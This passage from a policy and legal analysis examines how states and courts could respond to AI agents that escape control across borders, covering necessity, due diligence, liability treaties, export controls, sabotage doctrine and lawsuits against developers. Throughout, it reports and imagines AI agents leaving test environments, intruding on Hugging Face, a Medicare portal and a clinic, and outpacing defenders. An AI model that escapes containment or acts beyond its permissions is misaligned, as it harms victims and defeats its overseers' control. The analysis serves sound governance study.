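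Security researchers also worked out how to calculate the list, and began registering the names first. At first, one small company, Support Intelligence, paid to register 500 names a day. In February 2009, it began working with Microsoft, other security companies, law enforcement and domain registries, which manage endings such as .com. ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, helped with contacts and agreed to consider waiving contract rules that hindered the effort.

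The author responded with a new version. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 domain endings, many of them belonging to individual countries. According to The Rendon Group, the defenders had less than three weeks to organise cooperation with over 100 countries. Even if they blocked 99.9% of the names, 50 a day would still be available, and the author needed only one to reach some of the infected computers.

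*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), an account from ICANN's security team, reports that some national registries refused to block domain names without a court order. Because the list of names to block changed daily, even one day's delay could weaken the response. Other registries had outdated contact details or staff with no authority to act.

Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed said the coalition had kept the author from taking control of the infected computers. But all 15 interviewees were members of the coalition, and the author's intentions remain unclear, so it is hard to know how much harm the coalition prevented. Despite the blocking, nearly a million computers received the new version, which let infected computers exchange files directly and made the domain names less important.

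The coalition thought its biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers. Piscitello cites an estimate that about seven million were still infected in October 2009. Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group* reports that Conficker's author had still not been identified when the Rendon study appeared in January 2011.

Governments seem to have played a fairly small part. Piscitello lists the FBI, the Secret Service and the Defense Department among those who helped early on, so one person quoted in Route Fifty (2011) was too harsh in describing the US government's participation as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". But participants also complained that they gave the government information and got little back.

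An adaptive AI agent would be harder to stop than Conficker. It might change its methods within minutes, whereas Conficker's author took 38 days to release the second version and another 53 to produce the version with 50,000 names. An agent can also decide what to do next without instructions, while Conficker was relatively harmless as it waited for them. An agent might even read the defenders' messages. The Conficker coalition did not consistently encrypt sensitive information, and its members relied heavily on personal contacts to decide whom to trust.

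But as long as an agent depends on its developer's servers, that company alone can do what took more than 100 registries in 2009.

### What if one country refuses?

A single country that does not act can undo much of the work done elsewhere. For example, if responders shut down 99% of an agent's 1,000 copies, 10 copies remain. If their number doubles every three days, there will be 1,000 again in about 20 days. Shutting down 99.9% would leave one copy and delay the return to 1,000 by only another 10 days. The copies should spread more slowly the second time, because companies will have patched flaws and cancelled passwords.

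Countries may refuse to act for different reasons. Some lack a law that allows quick action, as with the registries that needed a court order. Governments can fix this beforehand by preparing legal powers and having judges available at night. But faster courts will not help if a country doubts the warning, hopes to study the agent or is content to watch it harm a rival.

If a country refuses to disable machines the agent is running on, the other countries can block internet traffic from it. This also harms its people and businesses, and the agent may get around the block through a third country. The other countries could also offer technical help or compensation for lost business, which is likely to be cheaper than isolating a large economy. If none of this works, the country under attack may consider disabling the foreign machines itself.

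### May a state act on servers abroad without consent?

If Singapore's government agrees, Dutch specialists may disable a machine there within the limits the government sets. If they act without its consent, they risk violating Singapore's sovereignty. *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann, 2023) notes that states disagree about whether sovereignty is itself a binding rule in cyberspace or only a general principle.

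A state that breaks an international obligation in an emergency may be able to plead necessity. Article 25 of the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, which a United Nations legal commission drafted, sets out the conditions. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as evidence of customary law. All of the following must be true:

1. The state is protecting an essential interest.
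2. That interest faces a grave and imminent peril.
3. The act is the only way to protect it.
4. The act does not seriously harm an essential interest of the affected states or of the international community.
5. The obligation that the state is breaking does not exclude the plea.
6. The state has not contributed to the emergency.

Lahmann illustrates the plea of necessity with malware that is about to burst a Norwegian gas pipeline. Specialists trace it to a server near Moscow and could destroy the server remotely, but they do not know who owns it. Under necessity, Norway would not have to prove that Russia was responsible, whereas countermeasures can only be taken against a state that has broken international law. Necessity is therefore especially relevant to an agent that nobody ordered to attack.

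If a copy of the freight agent were disabling the Dutch water supply from a country that refused to help, the Netherlands might meet the conditions for disabling that one server. It would first have to try other lawful solutions, such as blocking the traffic at home, even if they were more expensive. It would also need some idea of what else the server was doing, because the server might also hold a hospital's records. If the agent were only changing freight bookings, the plea would almost certainly fail.

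The extreme measures that Vermeer considered would be much harder to justify. A worldwide internet shutdown would seriously harm the essential interests of many countries. The Dutch government considers the loss of virtually the entire internet to be itself the kind of emergency that might justify a plea of necessity. Necessity also cannot excuse a breach of international law's most fundamental rules, such as the ban on aggression, so a country could not use it to defend nuclear explosions that amounted to aggression.

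Countries where AI developers are based could have trouble meeting the condition that a state must not have contributed to the emergency. A state is not automatically responsible for a private company's mistake, but Lahmann asks whether a state that neglects the security of its own networks may lose the right to plead necessity. A government that ignored repeated warnings about a developer could face the same argument.

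States have disputed the plea of necessity since the articles were in draft. In 1998, Britain objected that it would be open to "very serious abuse" across international relations. A state that invokes necessity first judges its own emergency, and a court may review that judgement only much later, if at all. Some scholars add that the plea favours powerful countries. Few small states would be able to disable a server in the United States or China, or willing to risk the response.

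Support for using the plea in cyberspace has grown, but it comes from a limited group of countries. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, lists eight that accept it under strict conditions: the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The list includes none of the major rivals in AI. Germany says a state may act before it has established where an attack came from, and that the more important the interest at stake, the lower the threshold for a "grave" peril. Sweden stresses that the plea will rarely be available.

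It is also unsettled whether a country that is not in danger may help one that is. If the Netherlands could not disable the server itself, it might ask the United States to do so, but Lahmann leaves open whether the emergency that excuses the Dutch would also excuse the Americans.

Governments could avoid some of these disputes by giving limited consent in advance. For example, they could agree that a foreign cyber emergency team may ask a local provider to disconnect a machine for a few hours, as long as the provider preserves the data and tells its own government at once. The country under attack would then not have to break into computers abroad, and the host country would keep control of its territory.

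## When must a state answer for AI developed on its territory?

Countries harmed by an uncontrolled AI agent could seek compensation from its developer or from the government that let the developer work on its territory. The government doesn't automatically owe it. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) make a state responsible only if the conduct counts as the state's own and breaks an obligation the state owes.

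### Whose conduct counts as the state's

The articles give four main ways in which this can happen:

- Article 4 covers the state's own organs, such as a ministry, an army or a public laboratory.
- Article 5 covers companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while they are acting in that role. A firm that runs border checks would qualify.
- Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
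- Article 11 covers conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

An ordinary AI developer fits none of these, even if it holds a licence and sells to ministries. In 1986, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, held that the United States was not responsible for everything done by the Nicaraguan rebels it had financed, trained and armed. To be responsible for the rebels' acts, it would have needed effective control of the particular operations. By that standard, a research grant or a defence contract does not make a government responsible for a company's mistakes.

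A state can also become responsible by adopting someone else's conduct as its own, though this is rarer. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the occupation was at first their own act, but it became Iran's once the country's leaders endorsed it and kept the hostages. A government might be in a similar position if it learned of an escaped AI agent, declared its support for what the agent was doing and refused to let anyone switch it off.

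Article 8 also refers to "a person or group of persons", and an AI agent is neither. Verfassungsblog (2024) finds no basis in rules written for humans for a proposal to attribute an AI system's conduct directly to a state, and turns instead to the state's duty to protect others. Lawyers can often avoid the problem by looking at what people did, such as starting the agent or ignoring the alert.

### The duty to take care

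Most leading AI developers are private companies, so most claims against states would rest on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other countries. This duty comes largely from disputes about smoke, naval mines and rivers.

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and forests in Washington State. Canada agreed by treaty to pay $350,000 for the earlier damage and to let a tribunal decide the rest. In 1941, the tribunal ruled that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also imposed controls on the smelter. The case is a good precedent for holding a state responsible for private pollution, but a weaker one when the government is unwilling,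 because Canada had accepted the arbitration.

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 people died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without the Albanian coastguard noticing, and Albania had failed to warn the ships. The court also accepted indirect evidence, since a foreign government can seldom collect direct proof on another state's territory. This approach would help a victim who cannot obtain an AI developer's logs. But a ruling would not guarantee payment. The court awarded Britain £843,947, and Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

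The *Pulp Mills* case of 2010 is more useful for judging a regulator. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised mills on the river between them. The ICJ held that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them and monitor both private and public operators. If a project may do significant harm across a border, the state must also make sure someone assesses the risk beforehand. The court found that Uruguay had failed to inform and consult Argentina properly, but that Argentina had not proved a breach of Uruguay's duty to protect the river. It treated declaring the first breach as sufficient redress and awarded no money.

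The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) sets out general articles on lawful activities that risk significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences". The commission decided against listing the activities, partly because new technology would soon make the list out of date, so AI is not excluded merely because the articles don't mention it. An AI agent that opened a dam would meet the requirement of physical consequences, but one that deleted bank records might not. Countries at risk have a right to take part in managing the danger, but they cannot veto the activity.

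If several states have authority over the same activity, the articles give priority to the state where it takes place. In the freight case, the training happened in Canada and the agent ran in Ireland and Singapore. Each country would therefore have to take care over what happened on its own territory, and none could answer a complaint simply by saying the others were responsible.

The ICJ strengthened the duty in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. According to Foster (2025), the court found that states must act with due diligence and do their utmost to limit climate change, and it outlined a way to establish causation. A state can breach this duty before anyone has traced a particular loss to its conduct, but a claim for compensation requires that link. The opinion isn't binding, and because it concerns greenhouse gases, it supports an argument about AI only by analogy.

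### What the government knew and could have done

A state does not breach the duty merely because an attack began on its territory. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), identifies two practical conditions. The state must have power over the source of the danger, and it must know of the danger or anticipate it.

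Knowledge is the harder condition to define for AI. In 2021, a UN group of government experts agreed that a state should act if it is aware of a wrongful cyber operation from its territory or "has been notified in good faith". They added that states need not monitor everything that happens on their networks.

If a state is responsible only for dangers it actually knew about, its government can avoid responsibility by not asking about them. OpenAI staff traced unusual network activity on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but nothing on the public record suggests that the US government knew about it. The Medicare case would also be difficult, because Australia would have to show that American officials knew of the danger by 18 June, when the agent entered the portal. OpenAI itself learned of the access only in August.

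Judging a government by what it *ought* to have known removes this reward for ignorance. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, urged the International Law Commission, of which he is a member, to examine that standard more closely. He argues that due diligence has historically included the vigilance expected of good government, and that better technology raises the level of knowledge one can expect of a state. On this view, the incidents of 2026 put every government with a major AI developer on notice. If such a government still has no reporting rules when a similar attack happens in 2027, it will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack.

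Just Security reasonably objects that responsibility usually depends on the harm being foreseeable, and an agent may do something nobody predicted. But a regulator only has to foresee that a capable agent with internet access and weak controls may enter someone's website, not which one. The objection is stronger when the behaviour is truly new and no earlier incident gave any warning of it.

The state must also have been able to do something useful. Oyarzábal wants the commission to take each country's capacity into account, but not to let the standard depend entirely on it. A country with no AI regulator might do enough by suspending a cloud account when another government asks. A country with a testing institute, a large regulator and the developer's head office should do more. A government with ample resources cannot excuse itself by saying that its parliament never gave it the power to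 act.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar duty from human rights law. It argues that states must regulate AI because they must protect life, including the lives of people abroad whom activities on their territory endanger. It relies in part on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has accepted that states can be responsible for significant damage to people outside their territory. This reasoning is persuasive for governments that accept such courts, but less so for the two leading AI powers. The United States does not accept that court's authority and has long read the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as applying only within its own territory. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it.

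### Does the duty bind online?

Governments disagree about whether due diligence is law in cyberspace or only good practice. In 2015, the UN experts described it as a voluntary norm. The Netherlands treats it as a binding obligation. Britain and Israel have said they do not see enough state practice to establish such a rule for cyberspace.

*Cyber Due Diligence in International Law* (2022), from the Oxford institute ELAC, takes the opposite approach. It argues that states already have a patchwork of duties to prevent, stop and remedy harm, and that these apply whatever technology causes it, whether a smelter or a computer. Opponents answer that due diligence is always part of a particular rule, such as one about rivers or embassies, and cannot create obligations in every field. They also point out that governments chose the word "voluntary" by consensus, which counts against the claim that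 those governments already felt bound.

The opponents of a rule specific to cyberspace have the better evidence on what states have accepted, but the dispute matters less when the harm is serious and physical. If an AI agent wrecks a foreign power station, the victim state can invoke the older duty against serious physical harm. Its claim would depend much more on the cyberspace rule if the agent copied files from a government portal.

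The International Law Commission may settle some of this. It added due diligence to its programme in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, to lead the work. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings asks whether the ICJ has allowed for a general obligation not to harm other states, or has kept due diligence as a standard attached to other rules. She leaves the question open in her first report, which the commission debated in July 2026. The commission's projects commonly take years, so a government dealing with an AI agent in 2027 should not expect an answer in time.

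### A state lab, a licensed lab and a published model

Suppose first that a defence ministry's laboratory loses control of an agent, which disables cranes in a foreign port. The laboratory is an organ of the state, so the state is responsible for its conduct even if the staff disobeyed orders. The ministry could not plead force majeure, an excuse for events beyond a state's control, if its own conduct had contributed to the situation or it had accepted the risk. The victim must still identify the obligation that the ministry broke. A claim of unlawful intervention might fail because intervention involves coercion, which is hard to do by accident. Damage to the cranes makes a claim about sovereignty or due diligence much stronger. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* also considers a state's failure, while developing or buying a military system,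 to make sure that the system complied with international law.

AISI's tests of July 2026 are a mild real-world parallel. Because AISI is a government body, its decision to give the agents internet access was Britain's decision. But the agents approached private GitHub users, and AISI found no resulting harm, so it is hard to say which state could complain or what Britain would have to repair.

Now suppose that a private laboratory holds a government licence. In March, the regulator receives two detailed reports that the laboratory's AI agents keep leaving their test environment. It could suspend the licence with a letter, but it does nothing. In April, an agent escapes and shuts down several hospitals abroad. The laboratory's conduct is still not the state's, because a licence to do business does not confer governmental authority, but the regulator's inaction is the state's conduct. The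 state knew of the danger and had the means to reduce it, and under *Pulp Mills* it must enforce its rules as well as write them. Under current law, this would be one of the easier due diligence claims to win.

Winning compensation could be harder. In 2007, the ICJ held that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but ordered no compensation, because it could not conclude that Serbian action would have averted the genocide. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, which depends on whether the harm would have happened anyway, from legal causation, which depends on whether the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. If suspending the licence would have switched off the agent, the victims could probably show both. If the agent had already copied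 its weights to another country, the regulator might show that suspension would have come too late.

In the third case, a company in one country publishes a model's weights, somebody in a second country runs the model as an agent and loses control of it, and the agent does $1 million of damage a day to businesses in a third. The victims' government takes five days to find the server and notify the country hosting it. A careful government could have had the server switched off within two days of being notified, but the host government takes ten. The agent does $15 million of damage in total, $8 million of it during the host government's eight days of delay.

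The other $7 million may go unpaid. The country where the company published the model could do nothing about the server and could not recall the weights. A claim against it would have to concern the release itself, for example that its officials allowed publication after seeing tests showing that the model would spread. If they had only a general fear that someone might misuse the model, the claim would probably fail. Under Article 39, the victims may also receive less compensation if they negligently left a known flaw unpatched.

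A state with a good claim may still have no court that can hear it. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. Canada and the Netherlands do, with exceptions, so the freight case might reach the court. If the claim is mainly about a company's losses, the company may have to try the other country's courts before its government can bring the claim.

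### Paying without fault

A state can take every reasonable precaution and still have an accident. A United Nations note on the International Law Commission's work quotes the lawyer Robert Rosenstock, who observed that a law of wrongful conduct does not cover harm caused by acts carried out with due care. The commission responded to this gap in 2006 with non-binding principles, under which the operator of a hazardous activity should normally compensate victims even without proof of fault.

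Spaceflight and nuclear power already have binding treaties of this kind. The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes a state absolutely liable for damage a space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight if the state launched the object, paid for the launch, or provided the territory or facility. A government is therefore liable for damage caused by a private company's rocket even if its officials were not careless. For nuclear plants, treaties from the 1960s instead make the operator liable, usually up to a limit, and require the government to cover any shortfall in the operator's insurance below that limit.

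| | Due diligence | Space Liability Convention, for damage on Earth | Nuclear liability treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The careless state | The launching state | The plant's operator, with state support |
| Must the victim prove carelessness? | Yes | No | No |
| Limit on the amount | None fixed | None | Usually |
| Who decides | A court or tribunal, if both states consent | The governments, then a commission whose award binds only if both agree | Normally the courts of the country where the accident happened |

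The space convention has had one serious test. On 24 January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. There were no known injuries. The United States helped Canada with the search and clean-up. Canada spent almost C$14 million and claimed about C$6 million from the Soviet Union. It presented the claim on 23 January 1979, a day before the convention's one-year limit expired. In April 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million in a settlement that did not mention liability.

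After more than three years, Canada recovered half of its claim and about a fifth of its costs. Still, a superpower paid a smaller country during the Cold War for an accident that had hurt nobody. It helped that Canada could identify the satellite and that the Soviet Union had joined the convention.

After Chernobyl, no country brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union, although radioactive fallout had damaged farming in much of Europe. The Soviet Union had not joined the nuclear liability treaties. Other governments could have argued that it had breached its duty of due diligence, particularly by warning them so late, but no court had jurisdiction without Soviet consent. Some of these governments had reactors themselves and were reluctant to set a precedent. Several countries, including Sweden and West Germany, compensated their own farmers.

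### Would either model work for AI?

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that cross-border harm is built into AI's global supply chains and is likely to become more frequent and severe. Tran thinks research on responsible AI has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected the question of who should pay afterwards. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2025) uses the nuclear industry as a model and proposes making developers of frontier models strictly and exclusively liable for the most serious incidents, up to a limit, and requiring them to buy insurance.

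One practical advantage of Trout's scheme is that victims would know whom to sue. But a limit that suits a reactor may be far too low for AI. The 1997 update to one of the main nuclear treaties set the minimum liability limit at 300 million special drawing rights (an IMF reserve asset), or roughly $400 million. The least damaging loss-of-control scenario that Stix and colleagues costed would do about $30 billion of harm, 75 times as much. Exclusive liability also means that no one else has to pay. In the freight case, the Canadian developer would pay even if the Dutch deployer's credit card and careless permissions had caused most of the harm.

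The space model would give governments a stronger reason to supervise developers. Suppose a country's AI industry has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage abroad. Under strict liability, the country would expect to owe an average of $200 million a year. An inspectorate costing $50 million a year that halved the risk would save it $100 million, for a net gain of $50 million. If victims recovered only half of their losses, as Canada recovered half of its claim, the inspectorate would save $50 million and the country would only break even. The example is hypothetical, but it illustrates how the incentive to supervise depends on how much compensation victims can collect.

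Identifying the liable state is also harder for AI than for satellites. Few countries launch rockets, and other governments can track the launches. An AI agent may be developed in Canada, deployed from the Netherlands and run on machines in Singapore, while someone in a fourth country has altered its weights. Under the space convention, states that launch jointly are each liable for the whole loss, which they then divide among themselves. Copying that rule would help victims, but Singapore might reasonably object to paying for damage done by a Canadian model just because a customer rented a machine there.

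The convention's definition of damage also fits AI poorly. It covers death, injury and loss of or damage to property, but many AI incidents would cause lost business, stolen data or days of checking systems for an intruder. A workable AI treaty would have to name such losses. Negotiators might start with the cost of investigation and clean-up, which victims can document and which was the subject of Canada's claim.

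In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict liability for damage their space objects caused on the ground. Both launched rockets, either could be hit by the other's debris, and neither expected to pay very much. The United States and China are in a roughly similar position over AI, but the possible damages are far larger, which makes a political agreement harder to reach. They might accept strict liability for a narrow event, such as the escape of an agent from a government laboratory, long before they accepted it for everything their companies sell.

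### Countermeasures and sanctions

A state that breaches due diligence and refuses to make amends may face countermeasures. The articles allow the injured state to break an obligation of its own towards the wrongdoer, for example under a trade agreement, as long as it follows these steps:

1. It asks the other state to stop the breach and make reparation.
2. It gives notice of the countermeasure and offers to negotiate, unless it must act urgently to protect its rights.
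3. It suspends an obligation in proportion to the injury, as far as possible in a way it can reverse.
4. It resumes its obligations once the other state complies.

Countermeasures may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and their only lawful purpose is to get the other state to comply with its obligations. In principle, this makes them well suited to responding to recklessness. A country cannot take them against a rival just for having better AI. But the injured state first judges for itself whether there was a breach. If the other government believes that due diligence is voluntary in cyberspace, it will see the countermeasure as the only unlawful act.

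The effect of a countermeasure also depends on the states' relative size. The Netherlands could lawfully suspend a commitment to the United States or China and harm itself more than them. A group of countries could apply more pressure, but Article 54 leaves open whether states that suffered no injury may take part. Estonia has supported collective countermeasures against cyber operations, and France has rejected them.

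A government can impose many sanctions on a state that has not broken international law. It may refuse visas, end aid or cut voluntary cooperation simply because it is displeased. Such measures are easier to impose than those that require a breach, but also easier to use against a competitor that has done nothing careless. The United States has had powers since 2015, and the EU since 2019, to freeze the assets of people and organisations involved in serious cyberattacks. These powers are better suited to targeting someone who ordered an attack than a regulator who ignored a warning. The United States and China, the leading AI powers, can each veto binding UN sanctions against themselves.

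### Chip export controls

Advanced chips are a stronger lever because American companies design most of the best ones. In 2026, the US government extended its controls to computing power that customers use over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, announced the rule on 15 November and filed it the next day, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing limits on sensitive American technology by remotely using computers in other countries' data centres.

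The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a different exception.

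The rule is a measure against a rival, and the US government presents it only as that. None of its conditions concerns how safely anyone develops AI. It would restrict a careful Chinese laboratory that wanted 1,000 chips' worth of computing, but not a reckless American one. In the freight case, the American provider could probably keep supplying its machines in Singapore under the exception, whatever its customers did with them. The rule also removes an unenforced control on exporting the weights of some advanced models, which was more relevant to the danger of an escaped copy than a limit on chips is.

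Keeping computing power from a rival also limits the damage that its laboratories can do by accident with very large models. But a laboratory that trails a competitor and expects to lose access to chips may hurry, and the controls don't reward it for slowing down or taking more care.

The same controls could also be used for safety. A licence might require the data centre to keep records, verify its customers and answer an incident call within an hour. Under the rule, Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or bans on particular companies. It could do the same for countries that ignore warnings about dangerous agents. This would work only if buyers believed that complying would get them the chips.

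The new rule's legal basis is not entirely secure either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to give it more authority. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, and WilmerHale reads their role as a sign of disagreement within the government.

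Countries can use chip controls against China, although China can retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports. Chip controls are hard to use against the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so in theory the Netherlands has some leverage over everyone. But using that leverage against the United States would harm the Dutch economy and an ally on which Dutch security depends.

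### Access to markets

A country can instead make foreign AI developers' access to its market depend on how well their home governments supervise them. Aviation shows how this might work. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether a foreign government's safety oversight meets international standards, and if it doesn't, that country's airlines cannot add new services to the United States. The agency downgraded Mexico's safety rating in 2021 and restored it in 2023, after Mexico had corrected the faults.

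Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed something similar in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international body would certify whether each country's AI rules met agreed standards, and participating states would refuse imports that used AI from uncertified countries. This comes closer to punishing recklessness than any other tool that states could use without first proving a breach. The standard is public, it applies to friends as well as rivals, and a government knows what it must do to regain access.

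It is less certain to work on the largest countries. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls, and banks then treat them with more suspicion. In 2016, it found serious failings in American rules for identifying who owns companies, but did not list the United States. An AI body that needed American money and Chinese cooperation might be just as lenient with both countries.

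A large market could act without such a body. If the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada all demanded the same minimum oversight, American developers would have a commercial reason to support regulation at home. Shutting out models would also hurt the importing countries, whose hospitals and businesses might depend on them. Singling out one country could break trade rules unless the standard was genuinely about safety, which is another reason to write the standard down before a crisis.

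### The threat of sabotage

Under the harshest proposal, states would act against a country before its AI had harmed anyone. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that states will not tolerate a rival's bid for overwhelming AI superiority, because the rival could dominate them if it succeeded and everyone might suffer if it lost control of the AI. States would therefore sabotage the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, through physical attacks on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

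They believe that the threat already exists in practice and that governments should make it more stable. States could agree on which projects would provoke an attack, keep data centres away from cities and set out graduated responses so that a small act of sabotage would not start a war. A government that feared losing an expensive training run might then accept limits or inspections.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in a RAND commentary of March 2025, doubted that the threat would produce stability, because attacks might not reliably stop a project spread over many sites and the doctrine could encourage a state to strike early. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* that a nuclear launch is visible and its effects are certain, whereas a rival may not know how close an AI project is to a dangerous threshold or how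 long an attack would delay it. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing mainly that the alternatives are worse.

The critics seem right about visibility. Satellites can easily spot a data centre, but they cannot distinguish training a dangerous model from serving customers. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so a threshold based on data centre size would gradually become less useful. Inspections could help, though the threat would be less necessary against a government willing to accept them.

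Under MAIM, a project's risk of sabotage also depends more on its capability than on how careful it is. A cautious project far ahead would be in greater danger than a careless one far behind, because only the leader threatens to dominate. A country could therefore make its laboratories safer and remain a target. Of all these measures, sabotage could most directly affect both leading powers, but mainly because each could sabotage the other. Smaller states would have to live with the results of attacks they had no part in deciding.

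Bombing a foreign data centre would almost certainly be an unlawful use of force unless it met the strict conditions for self-defence, and a state can never use force as a countermeasure. Covert interference short of force could count as a countermeasure only if the target state had already breached international law, and trying to build a powerful model is not a breach. In the Corfu Channel case, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission after its ships struck mines there, partly to collect evidence. The ICJ ruled that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, even though the mines were real and Albania had failed to warn the ships.

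## How can AI companies be held to account across borders?

A person harmed by an AI agent acting from another country can pursue the company that built or tested it, instead of waiting for one government to bring a claim against another. Regulators may fine the company, courts may order it to pay compensation or change its methods, and prosecutors may charge it with a crime. Authorities and campaigners have begun to try most of these options since the incidents of 2026, but few of the options would compensate a victim in another country.

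Suppose a developer in California is testing an agent built on a model it has never sold. Without being told to, the agent gets out of its test environment, breaks into the computers of a private clinic in Rotterdam and deletes the appointment records. The clinic loses $2 million in cancelled appointments and repairs. It wants the developer to pay, and to run its tests more safely.

### When is a company irresponsible?

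A usable standard is to judge a developer irresponsible if it broke its own published safety policy in a way that made the incident more likely, or if it received a specific warning and did not respond as a careful company would. Outsiders can use documents to check for both. An accident alone does not show irresponsibility, because a capable agent may do something that nobody could have predicted.

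California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that does not follow its own. But a company can protect itself by promising little, because the law lists the subjects a framework must cover and mostly lets companies decide how strict to be. Regulators would still have to set a minimum standard.

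The second part is central to the dispute over OpenAI, which California sued on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. Ignoring a warning is clearly irresponsible, but missing one is irresponsible only if the company should have been looking. The standard therefore has to cover what a reasonable search of the company's own logs would have found, because otherwise a company would be safest not looking.

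On the public record, OpenAI does badly by this standard. Its staff saw a warning sign two weeks before the attack and let the test continue. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Anthropic does better, since it stopped its tests the day it found signs of trouble, and there is no public evidence that it ignored an earlier warning. But its logs had contained signs of an intrusion since April, and a regular search might have found them.

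OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may make a court reluctant to blame one company, but it is not a full defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a well-known American case of 1932, two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because neither had a working radio to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. And if every major AI developer has had the problem OpenAI describes, none of them can easily claim that the next incident was unforeseeable.

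### The European Union's powers

The EU can impose the largest fines. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual sales could owe up to $600 million. The Act applies to any company that puts such models on the EU market, wherever it is based.

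The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the commissioner Henna Virkkunen revealed that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. The office did so after finding that the documents the two companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

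The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November and had imposed no sanction by early December, according to the French technology site KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

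The clinic's first obstacle is that the agent was still in testing, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. He said this had happened with Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers contest his reading of the rules.

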